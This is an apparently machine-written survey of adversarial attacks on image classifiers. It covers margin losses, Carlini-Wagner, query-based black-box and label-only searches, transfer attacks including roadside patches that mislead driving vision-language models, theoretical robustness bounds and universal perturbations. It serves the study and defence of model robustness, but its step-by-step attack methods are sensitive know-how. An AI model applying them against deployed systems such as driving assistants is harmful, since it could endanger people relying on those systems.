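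The margin avoids this because multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and does not change the gradient's signs. Extreme scaling could still cause numerical errors, so Croce and Hein divide the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, this gives −0.6/1.8 = −0.33 at either scale.

They compared the losses on networks trained to resist small L-infinity changes. The figures are the average percentage of images the networks still classified correctly after the search, so a lower figure means a better search.

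| Loss | PGD, best fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Logit margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Scaled margin | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Switching from cross-entropy loss to margin loss gained more than four points, while the automatic step size gained one or two. The scaled margin was also more reliable than the plain one, which did up to 21 per cent worse on individual networks and at most 5 per cent better.

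### Weighing size against success

The best-known targeted method for small changes combines the margin with a penalty on distance. Carlini and Wagner look for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other logit − logit of the target, 0)

The second term is zero once the target class scores highest. Until then, the constant c sets its weight. In the three-class example with C as the target, the objective for a move of length r is r² + c × (1.8 − 4r) until the move reaches the boundary, and its minimum is at r = 2c. With c = 0.1, the search stops at r = 0.20, less than halfway to C, and the output stays at A. The smallest value of c that works is 0.225, which gives r = 0.45.

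A larger c would give the same answer here if the search were perfect. In practice, it makes the search move quickly towards the target class but do little to keep the distance small. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but produced larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore try 20 values of c by repeated bisection, with up to 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 per image. However, 1,000 steps usually came close to the final result.

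To keep the result a valid image, the method writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searches over w. An image file stores only 256 levels per value, and rounding to these levels can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the result and, if it no longer fools the classifier, adjust one pixel at a time to restore the effect.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven losses on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. The logit margin succeeded every time, but the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44 per cent of cases. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its changes to the image were about 25 per cent larger. The paper's explanation is that a probability barely changes near the original image and changes steeply near the boundary, so a weight c on the loss that is large enough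 to start the search is far too large by the end.

### Searching with scores

The main resource a black-box search uses is queries to the classifier. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common approaches for classifiers that return scores: estimating the gradient and trying random changes.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising without gradients, measures the slope along a few random directions instead of one pixel value at a time. For each direction u it queries the classifier a small distance σ to either side of the current image:

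estimated gradient = average of u × (loss(x + σu) − loss(x − σu)) / 2σ

Each pair of queries gives the slope in one direction. Averaging over directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which a search such as PGD can use in place of the true gradient.

Random search works without a gradient estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes SimBA, the simplest version, which picks a direction from a fixed set, adds it to the input or subtracts it, and keeps the change if the loss improves. In the three-class example, adding 0.1 to the first value improves the margin from −0.6 to −0.3, so the search keeps the change. Adding 0.1 to the second value helps only class C, whose score is too low to affect the margin, so the search discards that change.

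Square Attack does the same with square blocks of pixels. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), it often needs only a few dozen queries, while searching with labels alone usually takes thousands. But in experiments on ImageNet, *GSBA^K* (2025) found that every black-box method it compared achieved little when only a small number of queries was allowed.

### Searching with labels

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out that the label can flip only at a decision boundary, so a search that uses only labels has to stay close to one.

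A common way to find the boundary is to start from a second image that the classifier puts in the desired class. To steer a panda towards "ostrich", one mixes the panda image in equal parts with a photograph of an ostrich. If the classifier labels the mixture an ostrich, the boundary lies between the mixture and the panda; otherwise it lies between the mixture and the ostrich. Repeating the test on the half that contains the boundary narrows the search, and ten tests locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two original images.

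The early Boundary Attack walks along the boundary at random, keeping each step that stays in the desired class and brings the image closer to the original. Later methods use fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a search for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest.

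A single query is enough to compare two directions. In the three-class example, raising both input values equally reaches B after a distance of 0.283. Querying the point 0.283 away in a direction that leans more towards the first value also returns B, so the boundary is closer in that direction. Many such comparisons give an estimate of the gradient over directions. ARS-OPT, the method of Xu and colleagues, also uses the momentum of earlier steps to estimate the gradient slightly ahead of its current position.

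They tested it on Inception-v4 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average L2 distance from the original image, with and without using the gradients of two substitute networks to find promising directions. For images of this size, they count a distance below about 16.4 as a success.

| Search | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 46.6 | 9.3 | not tested |
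| Untargeted, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | not tested |
| Targeted | 65.5 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| Targeted, two substitutes | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

After 10,000 queries, the distance was 2.6 times as large in the targeted search as in the untargeted one. The substitutes helped most in the untargeted search with few queries, and by 20,000 queries they made almost no difference to the targeted search. They helped more on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, where the untargeted search with 10,000 queries succeeded on 30.7 per cent of images without substitutes and 78.8 per cent with two.

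Steering with very few queries remains difficult. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes this to the starting direction, which in traditional methods is often so far from the boundary that fewer than 100 queries cannot improve it much. Targeted searches also need an example of the target class to start from. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes the person steering has at least one and allows for several.

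### Carrying a change over from another classifier

A change found on a substitute can also serve as the starting point for a search on the target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a targeted search using only labels usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Starting such a search from a pattern made on a substitute reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350 in a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Half the images needed no more than 12 queries, so a minority that needed far more accounted for most of the average.

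An attacker can apply the substitute's change as it is, without any queries. How often this works can depend on which of two networks serves as the substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on ordinary digits and another partly on adversarial examples. Changes made on the first network misled the second in 19.6 per cent of cases, while changes made on the second misled the first in 40.9 per cent.

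Recent methods transfer better by altering an image's content instead of individual pixels. Many of them use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in stages. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly converts a photograph into the diffusion model's noisy internal form, adjusts that form using a substitute model's gradients, and uses the diffusion model to finish the picture. The search penalises results that look different from the original, as measured by another network, but sets no limit on pixel changes.

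They tested the results on ten other networks. DI-FGSM, an older pixel-based method that works within a budget, serves as the comparison.

| Substitute | DI-FGSM, average error on the others (%) | IDATA, average error on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.5 | 62.7 |
| Swin-B | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Mixer-B | 30.9 | 56.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 26.4 | 37.6 |

The last row excludes the substitute, but the paper's averages of 33.0 and 43.0 include it. The networks also misclassified about 10 per cent of the unaltered photographs, so the method did not cause every error.

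IDATA's advantage over DI-FGSM is mainly in attacks that transfer between types of network. When the attacks were built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, DI-FGSM produced an error rate of 75.8 per cent on VGG-19, another convolutional network, and IDATA produced 78.8 per cent. On Swin-B, a transformer, the rates were 17.7 and 59.3 per cent. Most of this gain comes from using a diffusion model at all, since DiffAdvMAP, an earlier diffusion method, reached 57.9 per cent.

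Pan and colleagues argue that changes transfer better when confined to an image's broad shapes, which networks tend to share, rather than its fine texture. But in their own test, this restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3 to 65.0 per cent, though it did make the altered images look more like the originals.

Transfer also occurs between vision-language models, which take images and answer in text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which recommend driving actions. In a simulator, they placed an optimised patch on a roadside advertising panel and counted how often a model recommended the unsafe action the patch was meant to produce. They found each patch with NES, using the similarity between a model's answer and a chosen sentence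 as the score. They estimated that each patch took about 6,000 queries, from 150 rounds with 20 random directions per round and two queries per direction.

In a scene at a pedestrian crossing, the success rates in per cent were:

| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

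The paper's main result is a transfer rate of 73 to 91 per cent across this scene and one on a motorway. This rate is a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for, so 58.3 on the other model and 76.0 on the original give 77 per cent. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, the paper reports 85 per cent, but its formula gives 101 per cent.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar image-processing components, which they say Dolphins and LeapVAD share. The success rates don't support this, because the LeapVAD patch worked more often on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. Each rate is based on only five simulated drives, with 8 to 12 frames from each, so differences of a few points mean little. The transfer itself is a much larger effect, since every patch misled both of the other models in more than half the frames.

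## Judging whether one input can be steered

A search can fail because it is weak or because no permitted change to the input would succeed. Distinguishing these cases requires estimating how large a change is needed without having to find one. The simplest estimate uses the logit margin at the starting image and the gradient of that margin with respect to the input. Mathematicians have also tried to prove that small successful changes must exist for nearly every image, whatever the classifier.

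### Margin divided by gradient

The three-weight classifier needed a change equal to its score gap divided by a norm of its weights. In a deep network, the gradient of the logit margin takes the place of the weights, and the rule becomes an approximation:

budget needed ≈ size of the margin / dual norm of the margin's gradient

The dual norm of the gradient is the most that an input change of size 1 can shift the margin, under the linear approximation. For an L-infinity budget the dual norm is L1, for an L1 budget it is L-infinity, and for an L2 budget it is L2. Each rival class has its own margin and gradient, as in the three-class example, so an untargeted search can pick the class with the smallest quotient of margin to dual norm.

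Suppose the margin is 1 and the weights have an average size of 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Networks often start training with weights of about this size. The L1 norm of the weights is then d × 1/√d = √d, so the L-infinity budget needed is 1/√d. For an MNIST digit, with d = 784, that is 0.036, or 9.1/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with d = 150,528, it is 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

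In L2, by contrast, the gradient and the change needed both have length 1 for either image if all the weights have the same size. But the photograph is a much longer vector than the digit. With a typical pixel value of 0.5, the digit has length 14 and the photograph 194, so the change falls from 7.1 per cent of the digit's length to 0.5 per cent of the photograph's.

All of this assumes that the margin stays at 1 as images get larger. If it grew in proportion to √d, the L-infinity budget would not shrink. Whether the tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues added up are enough depends on how far the score has to move, which training determines.

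A deep network adds a second uncertainty, because its gradient changes as the input changes. The estimate of the required change is too low if the gradient shrinks and too high if it grows. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the gradient's dual norm that holds for every input within the budget. If that bound is 10, for example, no change within the budget can alter the predicted class if it is smaller than a tenth of the margin.

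### When almost every point is near a boundary

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for a limit that would hold for every classifier. They used concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that nearly every point lies close to any set filling half the space. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, extending a hemisphere by 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50 to 55 per cent. In 1,000 dimensions, the same extension raises it to at least 99.6 per cent.

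The argument has four steps:

1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the input space. All points outside that region get some other class.
2. Extend the outside by ε in every direction. By concentration, it now covers nearly the whole space.
3. The points left over are the only ones that a change of length ε cannot move out of the class. Their total volume is tiny.
4. Let U be the highest density the class reaches, compared with an even spread over the whole space. The leftover points then hold at most U times their volume of the class's images.

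For images with values between 0 and 1 and an L2 budget, it follows that at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's images are either misclassified already or within ε of another output. The exponent is the one Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, correcting a misprint in the original theorem.

If a class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3 per cent of its images. The greatest distance between two 64-by-64 colour images is 111, so this change is very small.

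Real images are far from evenly spread, and the bound is very sensitive to this. If each pixel of an MNIST-sized image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, U is 2⁷⁸⁴ and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 13. The two most distant images in this set are only 14 apart, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about them.

The choice of norm also matters. The same formula applies to L-infinity, but a budget of 0.06 there gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not greatly improve this result in general, because some sets expand almost as slowly as the formula allows. Their result for changing a limited number of values is stronger. For an evenly spread class of 64-by-64 colour images, changing 256 of the 12,288 values is enough in 99 per cent of cases.

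They also asked whether having more pixels in itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, and proved that the distance needed to defeat every possible classifier grows exactly b times. Each image's length as a vector also grows b times, so the distance relative to the image stays the same. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. Networks trained on adversarial examples followed the theorem more closely, and doubling the side of the image doubled the distance needed to fool them.

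Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, yet the photographs were far easier to push into another class. This supports their view that the content of the images matters more than their size. Digits have large areas of identical neighbouring pixels, so they occupy less of the space, which makes U larger.

### Classes that occupy little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that this exception is a necessary condition for robustness. A classifier can resist small changes only if the images of at least one class are packed into a very small part of the space. They call such a class concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localised if some region holds at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images and has a volume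 of at most C × exp(−nε), where n is the number of input values and C is a constant.

The proof starts from the fact that an image keeps its class under every change of length ε only if it lies at least ε from the boundary of that class's region. In high dimensions, the outer layer of a region contains nearly all of its volume. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves 73 per cent of the volume in three dimensions and 0.003 per cent in 100. If most images in a class keep their class under these changes, they must lie in the small volume that remains.

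Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could concentrate in the same place. A second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the regions where the other classes concentrate, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under changes of length ε.

Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere for which the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useless. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density rises without limit towards that point, so its U is infinite. A flat cut separates the two classes, and a change of 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across it.

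The two papers are compatible. Shafahi and colleagues assume classes that are spread out, while Pal and colleagues show that a resistant classifier exists when they are not. But the second result gives no general method for finding that classifier, and the trained classifier a person is trying to steer may be much less resistant than the best possible one. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

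### What happened at higher resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both ideas by changing the size of pictures while keeping their content the same. They reduced each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, giving from 12,288 to 480,000 values per picture. The three datasets were VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture.

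They first measured localisation by fitting a tight box around the images of each class and writing its volume as exp(−λn). The fit needs more images than input values, so they used image sizes from 32 to 96 pixels and made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The average λ rose from 0.80 at the smallest size to 2.91 at the largest on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

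These values make the theorem's bound vacuous. The bound can exceed zero only if λ is at most slightly above π times the mean squared error of the change. For an error of 0.0001, that product is about 0.0003, but the lowest λ reported for any class is 0.66.

The measurements support localisation much better than separation. The box around all of VegSeed already has a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, so most of the shrinkage is common to every class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation too hard to test on real images. Generating thousands of variants from a few hundred photographs may also make a class look tighter than it is.

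Because the theory was inconclusive, they attacked 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four defence settings (none, JPEG compression, noise removal and training on adversarial examples), the four sizes and the three datasets. The attack took small gradient steps until the output changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error needed to change the output for 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this error for the most resistant network at each size, with the corresponding L2 length, √(n × error).

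| Dataset | Error at 64 pixels (millionths) | Error at 400 pixels (millionths) | Fall in error | L2 length at 64 | L2 length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 56.6 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.28 | 22 times | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Larger images therefore needed much less error per value, even though their classes were more localised. The size of the fall depends partly on which networks the table compares. On VegSeed, the most resistant network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For ResNet-50 alone, the error fell by a factor of 5.6.

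The total L2 length went up on all three datasets, so the larger images are harder to steer with a fixed L2 budget but easier with a fixed budget per pixel. The margin rule, with a fixed margin and gradient length, predicts a constant L2 length and a 39-fold fall in squared error. The enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues imply the opposite extreme, with no fall in error and an L2 length 6.25 times as great. The measured lengths grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, which is closer to the margin rule's prediction. Assuming a fixed margin therefore makes the larger images look moderately easier to steer than they are.

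One of the four designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before classifying it, so its network never receives a larger input. Without defences, the error needed on VegSeed still fell tenfold as pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Both the number of values an attacker can adjust and the size of the network's input seem to matter.

### The price of choosing the class

A targeted change has to reach one particular region, which may fill much less than half of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to this case. Let V₀ be the smallest share of the space that the classifier assigns to any class. The proof first extends the target region by a distance that depends on V₀ and then applies the usual argument. If γ is the mean squared error in the untargeted guarantee, the targeted guarantee holds at an error of

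γ × (1 + 2√(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

The added distance in this formula does not grow with the image, and it is 1.7 when V₀ = 0.1. An error of γ = 0.0001 corresponds to an L2 length of 1.1 for images 64 pixels wide and 6.9 for images 400 pixels wide. Adding 1.7 multiplies the squared error by 6.5 at 64 pixels and by 1.6 at 400, and this factor approaches 1 as images grow.

The theorem compares two guarantees and does not limit the ratio between the smallest changes that actually work. It also assumes bounded densities, as the untargeted theorem does, and the localisation measurements indicate that real classes violate this. The experiments are therefore the better guide. They give these ratios of targeted to untargeted error, averaged over target classes:

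| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

A ratio of 4 in squared error means a change twice as long, so choosing the class required only a moderately larger change at every size. For the hardest target class, the ratio fell from 6.25 to 3.15 on VegSeed and from 5.46 to 4.41 on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it started and ended at about 6.5. Steering was practical for every pair of starting and target classes.

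Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise on ResynthDB to numerical fluctuations, since the changes there were extremely small. The rise may also be due to the most resistant network at 400 pixels having a different design from those at the smaller sizes. The formula predicts only a modest fall on this dataset, from 8.0 to 5.6 with the measured errors and V₀ = 0.1. It predicts a large fall only if the error γ stays the same as images grow, and on ResynthDB the untargeted error dropped almost as fast as the number of values rose.

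### Networks with random weights

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry, the data or the networks. Studying an untrained network removes the influence of training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for a fixed image and a two-class convolutional network with random weights, one gradient step flips the output with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The L2 length of the step stays below a constant however large the image is. Since an image's length typically grows with √d, the relative change shrinks as 1/√d. Even a random linear classifier needs a change of about this order, so there is little room for a stronger result.

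The proof is a rigorous version of the margin rule. It shows that three things hold with high probability:

- the output at the starting image is at most a
- the gradient there has a length of at least C
- within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than enough to change its sign. The paper then shows that a single straight step also changes the sign.

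The first proofs for fully connected networks required each layer to be narrower than the one before, and later proofs dropped the conditions on width. An earlier proof for convolutional networks covered any width, but it needed larger changes to the input and did not show how to find them. The 2026 result requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much and a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step applied after each layer). The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, a very common activation function, although the paper conjectures that similar reasoning would work for it.

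These networks are untrained, so learning from data cannot be the whole explanation. But the proof does not apply to trained networks. It relies on random weights keeping the output small whatever the image size, which is another form of the fixed-margin assumption. Training can change both the margin and the gradient.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Training may also teach a network to rely on patterns that are easy to alter. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. If the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful when its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true on average after the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not, so the network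 learns to depend on some that a small change can reverse.

To test this, they picked a class for each CIFAR-10 image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and made that class the image's new label. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set would look wrong. A new network trained on it still achieved good accuracy on unaltered test images, so the small changes must have contained patterns that really do help to predict the class.

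A second experiment removed the fragile features by adjusting the pixels of unrelated images until a robust network's internal response to each one matched its response to an original training image. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network that had good accuracy and resisted small changes to its inputs. Training on images built with an ordinary network also gave good accuracy, but almost no resistance.

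This explanation accounts well for transfer, because two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. But it does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built some from which a new network cannot learn anything that generalises.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It scored robust and fragile features under four kinds of training, including ordinary classification, and kept the lowest score for each. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and fragile ones 0.307. They had scored 0.854 and 0.823 on the measure used by Ilyas and colleagues, which considers only classification. Fragile features look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than features that are useful in general. This makes little difference to someone steering an ordinary classifier, because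 it was trained on classification, where fragile features are useful.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation is that the features a network learns overlap. In this work, a feature is a direction in the list of numbers that a layer computes. A layer with m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it.

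An invented classifier shows how this can help an attacker. Its four input values are the evidence for classes A, B, C and D, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. One of its layers holds only two numbers, so the classifier stores A and C as opposite directions on one axis and B and D as opposite directions on the other. The logit for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the logit for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

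For the input (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10), the logits of A and B are 0.40 and 0.20, so the output is A. Lowering the first and last values by 0.06 and raising the middle two by 0.06 gives the input (0.44, 0.36, 0.16, 0.04), with logits 0.28 and 0.32. The output is now B, although A still has the most evidence. With four separate directions, the logits would be 0.44 and 0.36, and the output would still be A.

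The margin rule already includes this effect. The margin is 0.20 in both versions, but sharing doubles the L1 norm of the gradient from 2 to 4, which halves the required budget from 0.10 to 0.05.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task of this kind. The changes that PGD found were close to the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the output also altered the true class.

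The pattern was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a transformer and compared the overlaps between classes with the way each successful attack shifted the logits of the classes not involved. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two numbers and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The attacks still succeeded at ten, so most of the vulnerability there must have another source. The two-number network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 59 per cent against 89. The effect can also appear without a narrow layer. In that case, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that sharing is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

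In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that sharing may be the primary cause. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. The number of features stored per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99, and training on adversarial examples reduced both. But some of these networks were more resistant than their amount of sharing would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the directions matters too.

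Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The approximations were more accurate for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less sharing. In the network's final stage, images altered by PGD activated 351 dictionary features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

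Other measurements conflict with this interpretation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bereska and colleagues counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues accept the link between shared directions and vulnerability in controlled examples, but consider it unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. A direct test would change only the amount of sharing in such a network, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

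## Finding one pattern that works on many inputs

The searches described so far start again for every input, whereas a shared pattern takes one longer search. The pattern δ has to work across a sample of inputs x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, so the search changes to

maximise the average of loss(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over the sample, with δ within the budget

To find a targeted pattern, an optimiser minimises the classifier's average loss over many inputs, with the chosen class as the label. The same method finds patterns that make the classifier more accurate if the label is each input's correct class.

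Different inputs may need opposite changes. In the three-weight classifier, the pattern (0.06, −0.06, 0.06) raises every score by 0.21. It moves an input from B to A if the score was between −0.21 and 0, but moving an input from A to B requires the reverse pattern. Deep networks with many classes are much easier to steer with a shared pattern, though the pattern usually has to be larger than a change fitted to one image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that shared patterns for ImageNet typically use an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas a limit of 2 is often enough to reduce accuracy considerably when each image gets its own change.

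### Adding up changes to single images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns one image at a time:

1. Start with an empty pattern v.
2. Add v to the next image in the sample. If this already changes the output, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the budget.
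5. Go through the sample repeatedly until v changes the output on a chosen share of the images.

Each addition can undo what v achieved on earlier images, and nothing guarantees that the method will reach the chosen share.

Each pattern was computed from a sample of 10,000 images and limited to an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4 per cent of an average image's norm. Across six networks, the patterns changed the output on 82.0 to 90.3 per cent of new images. On CaffeNet, a random pattern of the same norm changed only about 10 per cent. Many different patterns work, and shuffling the sample produced GoogLeNet patterns with cosine similarities of at most 0.1. The GoogLeNet pattern also pushed most images into a few classes, although the search did not aim for any particular class.

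How well a pattern transferred depended on the network used to make it. Under the L-infinity budget of 10, the pattern made using VGG-19 changed 53.6 to 73.5 per cent of outputs on the other five networks, while the one made using GoogLeNet changed 39.2 to 46.2 per cent.

### Following the average gradient

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the separate DeepFool searches with stochastic gradient steps, which most later methods also use:

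1. Draw a small batch of images, such as 128, and add the current pattern to each.
2. Compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the pattern.
3. Move every pattern value by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value outside the budget back to the limit.
5. Repeat with new batches, going through the sample several times.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can be used to optimise one pattern for many images instead of a separate change for each. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) recommends drawing batches of images because finding a pattern that works on new inputs typically requires a large sample.

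The average loss can be a poor guide to how many images a pattern fools, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern gives a loss of 100 on one image and 0.1 on nine others, while another gives a loss of 3 on all ten. The first has an average of 10.09 against the second's 3, but it fools the classifier on only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss for each image. With a cap of 9, the first pattern's average falls to 0.99 and the second's stays at 3, so maximising the average now favours the second pattern.

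They compared the older method, which adds up single-image changes, with the newer one, which takes gradient steps. Both used the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and a budget of 10. On Inception-v1, the older method lowered accuracy on new images from 69.7 to 40.7 per cent in 9,856 seconds, while the newer one lowered it to 19.8 per cent in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, accuracy fell from 70.9 per cent to 36.0 per cent with the older method and to 22.5 per cent with the newer one.

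The step rule also affects how much the pattern lowers accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2 per cent accuracy, a pattern found with steps proportional to the gradient lowered accuracy to 42.6 per cent, while one found with steps using only the gradient's sign lowered it to 13.8 per cent.

### Taking the leading direction

One can also look for a direction to which many inputs are sensitive, without repeatedly updating the pattern and measuring the loss:

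1. Compute the input gradient at each image and scale it to length 1.
2. Start with a random direction v.
3. Multiply each gradient by its dot product with v, add up the results and scale the sum to length 1. This gives a new v.
4. Repeat step 3 until v settles.
5. Scale v to the budget, try it with both signs and keep the better one.

Averaging the gradients instead can fail because they can cancel. If four inputs have gradients (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the average is zero, but every gradient has a component of size 3 along the first axis. The procedure finds that axis, even after the gradients are scaled. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explains mathematically why this approach works.

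*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) describes a method that needs neither labels nor a loss. It searches for the pattern that most disturbs the output of a chosen hidden layer across 64 images. With a budget of 10, the best patterns changed the classifier's output on 52 per cent of 50,000 images for VGG-16, 60 per cent for VGG-19 and 44 per cent for ResNet-50. A pattern computed from only 16 images reached 56 per cent on VGG-19. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed about 3,000 images for similar results. One likely reason is that each image provides information about how thousands of hidden values respond to the input, whereas the loss provides only one gradient per image.

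The method depends on different inputs being sensitive to changes in the same directions. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) collected FGSM changes for many MNIST digits and took their five leading directions. On average, random combinations of these directions changed 36 per cent of an ordinary network's outputs, but 1.7 per cent for a network trained with adversarial examples.

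In a recent comparison outside image classification, the leading direction worked better than gradient steps. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, tested neural networks that correct errors in transmitted messages. They limited each pattern to a thousandth of the signal's L2 length and gave both methods 50 batches of samples. In one setting, the CrossMPT network normally got one message in 50,000 wrong. The rate rose to one in 9,800 with random noise, one in 640 with gradient steps and one in 340 with the leading direction. Running PGD separately on each message raised it to one in 26.

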